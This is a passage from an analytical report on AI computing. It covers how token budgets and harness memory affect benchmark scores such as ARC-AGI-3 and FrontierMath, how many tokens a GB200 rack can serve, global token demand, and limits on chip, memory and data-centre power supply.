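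The set soon became easier for reasons other than Epoch AI's spending. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had produced with an unreleased model and published.

### A better score for less money

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differ in that the higher score cost less. This test replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a total cost of about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between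 moves and compacts long histories.

Astra gained more from a harness with better memory than from extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from low to max lifted its score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent and cut the cost by nearly a third, perhaps because a better plan needs fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, which has the better memory, Astra already scored 98.0 per cent on the low setting, so extra reasoning could add at most two points.

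OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent, though Strands Agents was advertising its own harness.

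This case counts against the argument's third premise, that the extra capability takes much more computing per task, because here it took less. It also complicates the first premise, because the published score understated what the public could get. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so its customers already had the better memory, while the official test was run without it.

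ARC Prize still has a good reason to report the Standard score. Using the same plain harness for every company makes models easier to compare, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it.

### Where the curve flattens

McFadyen and her colleagues plotted success against the number of tokens, using up to twelve models and seven tests, because two spending levels can't show where extra computing stops helping. They called a curve flat at the limit if it was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The last column of the table shows their average gains on the same scale.

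| Test | Range of tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical answers | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |

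On the medical test, all six models' results levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is probably getting nearly all the benefit that more tokens could add. Results on software repairs had nearly levelled off by 16 million tokens. On command-line tasks, every model was still improving at the token limit, and the gain looks small only because the range tested was narrow. The mathematics figure is the least certain because it comes from twelve problems and varied widely between models.

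Gains from extra computing showed the least sign of levelling off in cybersecurity. All ten models on AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens. AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. If the first doubling costs $1, the tenth costs $512.

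AISI offers a partial explanation of why some performance curves keep climbing as the token limit rises. In its cybersecurity tasks and METR's programming tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions, so each increase in the limit lets the agent complete slightly longer jobs. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a model at the current frontier completes cybersecurity tasks about two hours long 80 per cent of the time. With 50 million tokens, it achieves the same success rate on tasks about fourteen hours long.

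Very long runs also have limits. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens each on open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where a solution can always be a little better. They compared each agent with a policy of repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result. That policy improves at a predictable rate because each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so an eleventh attempt has a one in eleven chance of beating the first ten. At first, some agents improved faster than this policy because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than the policy, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens.

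On one packing problem, the best way to use 100 million tokens was to split them among three runs. Based on ratings from Liu and colleagues, three runs would beat one long run about 82 per cent of the time and ten short runs about 89 per cent of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that some newer models did better on mathematics with one long run than with ten short ones, but with a budget of only 10 million tokens. Runs apparently need to be long enough to make progress and should end before they stop making it. In programming contests, the best human competitors kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off, and overtook them.

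*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), where agents had to improve other models, suggests why agents slow down. On harder tasks, they used extra tokens to refine their first strategy and seldom found a better one. Among ten agents with a similar job in *RSI Arena* (2026), those that used more chip time for experiments did not produce models that people rated higher, but ten agents are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

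More computing per task can make up for a weaker model only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing per task to match the original. In every generation of models, scores eventually level off as computing per task increases, and models with more training score higher at any given amount of computing per task.

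### What laboratory staff use and what subscribers get

This gap for ordinary customers depends on how much more computing the laboratories use, and published figures range from about ten times to more than ten thousand times as much. The lowest figure comes from comparing one research run with the most generous consumer plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, worth about $1,250 at current list prices. He reckons, from an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a subscriber who uses a $200-a-month plan to its limit gets about 3 million tokens in the same time. A typical subscriber uses about a fiftieth as much as the run did.

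The tenfold ratio holds only if the subscriber's allowance is spread evenly over the month. The month's allowance, about 60 million tokens, would cover the Anthropic run almost twice if the plan let the subscriber use it in bursts. But a laboratory can do many such runs at once, and Anthropic's run used a model that subscribers couldn't buy.

The best figure for staff as a whole is still OpenAI's own, which put its average employee's use of reasoning tokens at fifteen times the median subscriber's. The heaviest users are far above that. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026) reports that one OpenAI engineer processed 210 billion tokens in a week in March 2026, the most of any employee. That is about 15,000 times the weekly allowance of the $200 plan. But the 210 billion probably includes text that the models read, and agents reread a great deal, whereas Parekh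 counts only the text they write. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's figure of 10,000, which Zvi quotes, may be about right for such a person or for a whole company, but it is much too high for a typical researcher if OpenAI's average is typical.

Heavy use extends beyond the laboratories. The Star reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, estimates that he uses up to 10 billion tokens a week. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* estimates that Meta spends at least about $50,000 a year per employee on tokens at list price. By contrast, developers who use Anthropic's coding tool spend an average of $13 a day, according to company documentation reported by Dataconomy. At that rate, the cost of the 36-hour research run would cover about three months of daily use.

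### Whether a ceiling that anyone can buy is hidden

One could object that none of this capability is hidden. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers within days. Programmers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison. Anyone able to pay could then repeat a $300 attempt at an Erdős problem. OpenAI had no special access to that result, and Epoch AI published its harness for others to use. On this view, customers who don't pay for a hundred attempts have decided that the answer isn't worth the price.

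Price is the strongest part of the reply. One $300 attempt costs more than a year's subscription at $20 a month, and most attempts at hard problems fail. Subscriptions also limit use, so a customer who wants to continue past the limit must pay by the token, which makes the bill hard to predict. A pharmaceutical company might spend $10,000 on repeated attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, if success were worth millions, but a student with the same question could not afford to.

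Lack of know-how is also a barrier, though a less reliable one. In early 2026 two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, were the first to get a released model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to solve one of Epoch AI's open mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the same problem at least some of the time in its own harness. All of them had the ability before anyone had shown it. Someone also had to choose the problem and build a way to check the answers, which is hard for most people outside mathematics and programming.

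But AISI found that operators needed no particular technical skill to get the gains it measured in simulated cyberattacks. They only had to allow more tokens. Developers can also build good memory and tools into their products, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, so that users need no know-how.

The objection therefore holds for large companies and well-funded researchers, who can buy nearly everything a released model can do. The reply holds for most individuals, at least on long tasks with a reliable way to check the answer, where a bigger budget makes the most difference. That supports the first premise for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, but very little for medical advice. It does not show that chips are scarce, because a job that uses a hundred times as many tokens would cost about a hundred times as much even if half the world's chips were idle.

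## What it takes to serve a model, and how much the world's chips could serve

Serving capacity is the number of output tokens per second that a given stock of chips can produce when running a given model. Chips are scarce if people want more tokens at the going price than this capacity allows. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated serving capacity for much of the world's newest hardware, starting from the specifications of a single rack. Outsiders can follow the calculation and see which assumptions matter.

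### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The example uses Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with about a trillion weights, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The rack can do 720 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. It has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can read from it at 576 terabytes per second. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so reading all of them once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

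Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. In the reading stage, called prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens together. At 64 billion operations per token, that takes 0.7 milliseconds. The chips also relate each token to the ones before it, a step called attention, which brings the total to about 1 millisecond. They can fetch the weights once and use them for every token of every prompt in the batch. Ten prompts need about 10 milliseconds of arithmetic but still less than 1 millisecond of fetching, so the speed of arithmetic limits the reading stage.

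As the chips process text, they store a set of numbers for each token in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), so the model can use earlier text without processing it all again. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens. Compression keeps the cache this small but requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention while the model generates text.

In the writing stage, called decoding, the model produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model, and the chips fetch the weights and the stored context again in each pass. When Kimi K2.6 serves only one user, the chips fetch just the 32 billion weights it uses for that token, but this still takes about 300 times as long as multiplying by them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units,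 therefore limits decoding, and most of the arithmetic units are idle.

### Why one rack serves hundreds of people at once

Operators use the idle units by batching, which means generating one token for each of many users in the same pass. The chip fetches the weights once per pass for the whole batch, but it must fetch each user's stored context separately.

For a batch of B requests of this size, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request for reading and 0.5 for writing, or 1.5B in total. Fetching the weights about a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, and fetching the stored contexts adds 0.5B. The two kinds of work can overlap, because operators can use spare arithmetic during the writing of one batch to read prompts for the next. This technique is known as chunked prefill. The time for the whole batch in milliseconds is then whichever total is larger:

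$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

The two are equal at a batch of about 870 users. These are the theoretical rates for several batch sizes, before any allowance for inefficiency:

| Users in the batch | Time to finish the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 seconds | 447,000 | 890 |
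| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

Going from one user to a hundred slows each user by about 5 per cent and multiplies the rack's output by nearly a hundred. Past 870 users, the rack's total output stops rising, and each new user slows down all the others. The exact threshold is uncertain because Epoch AI gives the time for the arithmetic in writing as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in another. The lower figure would put the threshold at about 1,090.

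Batching also explains why a fast answer costs more than a slow one. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference in September, lists an "Ultrafast" option for GPT-6 Astra that writes up to 300 tokens per second, up to eight times the standard speed, at six times the price. The standard speed would then be just under 40 tokens per second, close to the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum users will accept. Smaller batches are one way to offer such speed, though OpenAI may also run the option on different hardware.

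Another technique, speculative decoding, gets several tokens out of each fetch of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own. This can triple the speed of writing while memory is the limit. A whole request speeds up by closer to 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique does not speed up reading. It does not help once arithmetic is the limit.

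### From the specification to 400,000 tokens per second

With all of this included, Epoch AI's theoretical rate is between 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second per rack. Real racks are slower, because chips rarely reach their stated speeds and lose time passing data to one another. Epoch AI therefore fitted its model of serving speed to 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's database. The runs used Kimi K2.5, a predecessor that appears to have the same structure. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

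These corrections bring the rate down to about 400,000 tokens per second. Slower arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the drop, since 65 per cent of 640,000 is 416,000. Unless each pass yields more than one token, the fixed delay alone keeps each user below 200 tokens per second, so nobody would get the speeds in the last column of the table. The delay also makes large batches more attractive, because it is the same for any number of users. Without speculative decoding, the threshold under the corrected formula is about 4,500 users, each getting about 65 tokens per second.

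Epoch AI never tested the 400,000 figure on a full rack, and the largest runs in the database used far fewer chips. On average, Epoch AI's theoretical model overestimated the measured speeds fivefold, though by less in the runs with the highest output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports lower speeds for requests of the same length. In its results from June and July 2026, Nvidia's B200 chips each produced 1,244 tokens per second running Qwen3.5 and 956 running MiniMax M3. Both models have fewer than half as many weights as Kimi K2.6, yet Epoch AI's figure works out at about 5,600 tokens per second per chip. The comparison is rough, because the B200 systems were not 72-chip racks and SemiAnalysis measured them at a different speed per user. If the measured rates were typical, though, the world total for short requests would be about a fifth of Epoch AI's.

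### Why long prompts cut output so sharply

At the end of 2025, the world had about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have 1.5 times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculated how much these racks could produce in total for three lengths of request. The first represents ordinary use, the second is typical of coding agents, and the third represents a long agent session. The last column adds the input tokens.

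| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls fortyfold from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because the chips process 16 times as much input for each answer of the same length. Input and output combined fall by a factor of less than three.

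The rest of the fall comes from attention. The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples this work. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, attention takes about 0.3 milliseconds of the 1 millisecond spent reading. A prompt 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic for the weights and about 256 times as much for attention, so reading it takes roughly 85 milliseconds. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users instead of 870.

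The figure of 500 million is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens. But an agent sends nearly the same history again at each step, and a provider that has stored the earlier context needs to process only the new part. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of a programmer's input tokens are already stored in this way. However, a stored context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for fewer than 3,000 of them alongside the model's weights.

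### How the assumptions change the total

The GB200 and GB300 make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing. If the other chips served Kimi K2.6 equally well, the totals would be two and a half times as large, but many of those chips are older and less suited to serving it.

Other assumptions make the totals too high. Epoch AI assumes that every chip serves users day and night, but developers also need chips for training and experiments, and demand is higher in working hours than at night. Epoch AI also estimates that much of the world's AI computing goes to companies other than the leading developers.

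Kimi K2.6 is also weaker than the best models. It scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the level of GPT-5 in August 2025 and 8 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, so Epoch AI guessed at production costs from prices. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI assumed that Moonshot sells close to cost and that half of OpenAI's price is profit. A million GPT-5.5 tokens would then cost about $15 to produce, nearly four times as much as a million from Kimi K2.6. If chip time accounts for the whole difference in cost, the world's racks could produce about 5 billion GPT-5.5 tokens per second for short requests and 130 million for the longest.

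### How many tokens people use

Google, which publishes the longest series of token counts, reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that it processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 1.2 billion per second. Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those per second are output tokens, assuming that the total includes input and that Google's requests have the same ratio of input to output as Epoch AI's short example. Exponential View, a research group, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

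Those 5 billion tokens are about 3 per cent of what the racks could process in short or medium requests, and 8 per cent in the longest. A newer estimate from Exponential View is more than twice as high. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy* cites a newsletter's summary of it, which put the world's total above 30 quadrillion tokens a month, or nearly 12 billion per second. That would be between 6 and 18 per cent of the capacity at the end of 2025, and chip makers have delivered more racks since then.

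Nobody has a reliable count of the whole market. I/O Fund, an investment site, put the total at 11 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, about a third of Exponential View's newer figure. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China alone used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in the first quarter, or about 4.2 quadrillion a month. Subtracting that and Google's 3.2 quadrillion from I/O Fund's total would leave about 3.6 quadrillion for OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else outside China.

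Epoch AI also asked how many tokens programmers would use if they all used AI as much as the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend up to $300 each a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens at the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. They would need about 200 million output tokens per second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion at Apple's limit and Kimi K2.6's price.

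The lower figure fits within the racks' capacity at every request length. The higher one fits if prompts have 25,000 tokens, but is eight times the capacity if they have 128,000. The higher figure is also calculated as if a spending limit were average spending. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every working day, the total would exceed $1 trillion a year. According to the summary Kostov relays, the whole generative AI industry earns about $175 billion in 2026. The 4 billion is therefore better read as an estimate of what programmers might use if they didn't have to pay for it themselves.

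### Whether demand is outrunning supply

Epoch AI's case for a coming shortage depends more on how fast computing supply and use are growing than on their current levels. Epoch AI estimates that the world's arithmetic capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1, and that serving capacity for a fixed model grows at the slower of these two rates. The number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year.

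At those rates, use would grow nearly three times as fast as capacity each year. Starting from 5 billion tokens per second, it would fill the racks in a little over three years with short requests and a little over two with the longest. For a model that costs as much to serve as GPT-5.5 might, it would take about two years with short requests and one with the longest. These estimates are very sensitive to the growth rate. If use grew 4.6 times a year instead of ten, even the longest requests would take more than eight years to fill racks serving Kimi K2.6.

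That lower rate comes from Google's own recent figures. Google (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside customers were using its models directly at a rate of 7 billion tokens per minute. A year later the rate was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Growth in Google's total across all products has also slowed, from about fiftyfold in the year to May 2025 to sevenfold in the year to May 2026. VectorShift, summarising Alphabet's results, puts the total at 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025. Growth from there to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 works out at a little under fivefold a year. On this newer evidence, Google's use was still growing faster than the world's chips, but by much less than Epoch AI supposed.

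Slower growth does not prove that demand has slowed, though, because these figures count only tokens that were served. If Google ran short of chips, its count would grow more slowly while its customers waited. The earlier tenfold growth does not by itself show that demand exceeded supply either, since the available chips produced all of those tokens. If hardware accounted for a factor of 3.4, the remaining factor of about three must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle.

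Smaller models probably explain much of it, because the average token is very cheap. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reports the group's estimate that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Spread over 40 quadrillion tokens, that is about 75 cents per million, if the two estimates cover the same activity. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens averages about $14 per million. Free services and discounts for stored context lower the market average, but it could hardly be this low if most tokens came from the largest models. The total number of tokens therefore gives little idea of how many chips people want, since it counts a token in a search summary the same as one in a mathematical proof.

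Longer requests, by contrast, increase the number of chips needed to process the same number of tokens. According to I/O Fund, the bank Goldman Sachs forecasts that the world will process nearly 120 quadrillion tokens a month by mid-2030, over 80 per cent of them for agents, which send the long prompts that take up most capacity. The forecast implies growth of about 2.3 times a year from mid-2025, slower than Epoch AI's estimate for supply. But its starting point of 1.7 quadrillion tokens a month looks low, because Google alone was already processing 980 trillion a month in July 2025.

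Demand also depends on price, which Epoch AI tries to hold fixed in its analysis, though it cannot observe whether it has succeeded. According to the summary that Kostov passes on, each 10 per cent fall in the price of tokens raises use by 12 to 18 per cent. If the relation holds for larger changes and in both directions, a price rise of roughly 55 to 90 per cent would halve use. If demand were twice capacity, tokens would then cost more and some customers would be disappointed, but the service would still be available. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the price of a fixed model would have to double or nearly triple every year once the spare capacity had gone.

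But prices mostly fell in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, that Anthropic had also announced cuts, and that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models. An index of spending on tokens had also begun to fall. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, cautions that such an index can fall because prices drop or because customers switch to more efficient models. Either change would ease the pressure on chips, and neither looks like a sign of a general shortage.

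However, Epoch AI did not predict a general shortage. It expected token prices to rise for the largest models while everyday users moved to small ones, and the switch to cheaper models fits that prediction. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* discusses developers' limits on heavy users with the policy researcher Lennart Heim. These limits also suggest that capacity was tight in places even as average prices fell. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured ability. Many customers evidently don't regard the two as interchangeable, so spare capacity for Kimi K2.6 may be little help to someone who wants Claude.

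The best test of Epoch AI's prediction would follow the price of one large model over time. The price of OpenAI's flagship rose from $30 per million output tokens in April 2026 to $50 in September, which fits the prediction, but the flagship also changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which may simply cost more to run. Later in September, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which 赛博禅心 describes as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price.

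## How fast the supply of computing can grow

If customers want more computing than the world's chips can provide, how long they wait depends on how quickly manufacturers, builders and power companies can add more. Epoch AI estimates that serving capacity has recently grown 3.4-fold a year. That rate can continue only if every stage of supply, from chip factories to grid connections, keeps up.

### Limits on the level and limits on growth

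A limit on the level of supply would stop the world's computing from rising above some amount, however long people waited. A limit on growth only restricts how fast it rises. Suppose that serving a capability to everyone who wants it takes R times as much computing as is now available for it, and that the available computing grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

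| Computing needed, relative to what is available | Wait at 3.4-fold growth a year | Wait at 2.5-fold | Wait at 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 100 times | 3.8 years | 5.0 years | 13.7 years |

Computing can delay wide deployment for long only if growth in supply is limited and R is large. The delay can occur even if adding chips would eventually make the capability common. A shortage today doesn't by itself imply a long delay, since a threefold shortfall disappears within a year if supply grows 3.4-fold in that time. The formula assumes that other uses don't take the new chips and that R stays fixed, although R falls whenever a model needs less computing to run.

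### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expected to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. But the total also leaves out many buyers of AI chips. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investor site, reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, of which $47.5 billion came from customers other than the largest cloud companies.

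Spending looks set to rise again in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, about 37 per cent more than in 2026. Nvidia's Colette Kress forecast in August that the five largest would spend about $1.3 trillion, though her company sells much of what they buy. If Fitzgerald is right, these companies' purchases of computing would grow 2.5-fold only if each dollar bought about 80 per cent more computing than in 2026. Better chips increase how much computing a dollar buys, but rising prices for parts reduce it.

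The companies are also running out of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. They can borrow, and Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company could fund its plans. But Epoch AI points out that AI investment is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so faster growth in computing production would require dramatic economic changes.

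Microsoft's latest results show that delays in finishing data centres can limit the supply of computing even when a company has the money and customers to expand. The company cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

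### Chips and memory

A cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of lead times. Upgrading an existing one takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML. If orders rise suddenly, factories therefore cannot make many more chips within a year unless they have spare capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is slower than the 3.4-fold growth in serving capacity. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock must eventually grow at about the same rate, because most of the chips in use will be less than about a year old. The two estimates may measure computing slightly differently, but the gap suggests that supply growth could slow even without a new bottleneck.

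Individual suppliers can still grow much faster for a time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and newer chips were more powerful. The third-quarter shipments had about as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced one to two million H100s in all of 2024.

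AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, so a shortage of HBM directly affects the serving of models to users. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, had 58 per cent of HBM revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21 per cent each, according to the Taiwanese news report *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」* (UDN).

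SK Hynix makes the strongest case that memory is the tightest constraint on the supply of computing. In October 2026 it warned that the global memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers had already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity. New capacity takes years to add. SK Hynix broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026 and doesn't plan to start mass production there until the third quarter of 2029. The plant will stack and test memory made in South Korea, so it will not relieve a shortage of the memory chips themselves.

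SK Hynix's accounts support the claim that memory is scarce now. Its operating profit was about 80 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, which would be hard to sustain if buyers could easily go elsewhere. That margin also gives SK Hynix and its rivals a strong reason to expand, and SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025. Companies that sell memory, however, have an interest in customers believing that it will stay scarce, because customers will then sign longer contracts at higher prices.

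A shortage through 2030 would mean that customers want more memory than manufacturers can make, even as output rises. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects supply and demand to become more balanced after 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. Investors are less sure that demand will last that long. The company's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that delays in building data centres would slow AI spending. If there are too few data centres to house new chips, making more memory would not increase the supply of computing.

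### Buildings and their power

A data centre costing a few billion dollars usually takes one to two years to build, and Epoch AI estimates that a very large one takes one to three years. Some projects are much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, its site in Memphis, in 122 days. But Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), may take four to five years.

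The largest operating AI site in September 2026 was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The second annual rate is about 1.4 times the first, which is close to the 40 per cent a year by which AI hardware has been improving its energy efficiency. Computing can therefore grow considerably faster than the electricity supply, though growth at the largest site doesn't show how fast the total is growing.

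OpenAI's Stargate project illustrates the scale that developers want. Epoch AI expected its American sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026, all at Abilene, Texas. Capacity would have to grow thirtyfold in about three years, roughly tripling each year. By September, Oracle had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's conversion, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Epoch AI thinks the last two started up around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed it.

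Stargate is only part of OpenAI's computing. The company put its total at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic said in October 2025 that a deal with Google would bring it well over a gigawatt during 2026. Anthropic forecast in a July 2025 paper that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The paper urged the government to make it easier to build power supplies.

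AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly equal to New York State's peak electricity demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts.

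That projection is hard to reconcile with AI's recent growth. If AI computing grew 2.5-fold and its energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent each year, its power capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year. AI data centres alone would pass 108 gigawatts by early 2028. Their actual use would be somewhat lower, because they don't always run at full power. Even so, either the IEA's figure for 2030 is too low or the growth of AI computing will slow well before then.

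### Waiting for the grid

In the spring of 2026, J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said that long construction times and a lack of available power were causing a massive capacity crunch. Buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, he said in a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Renting one of Nvidia's newest chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48 per cent more than two months earlier. Bank of America analysts thought demand for the services of CoreWeave, another cloud company, would probably exceed supply through at least 2029.

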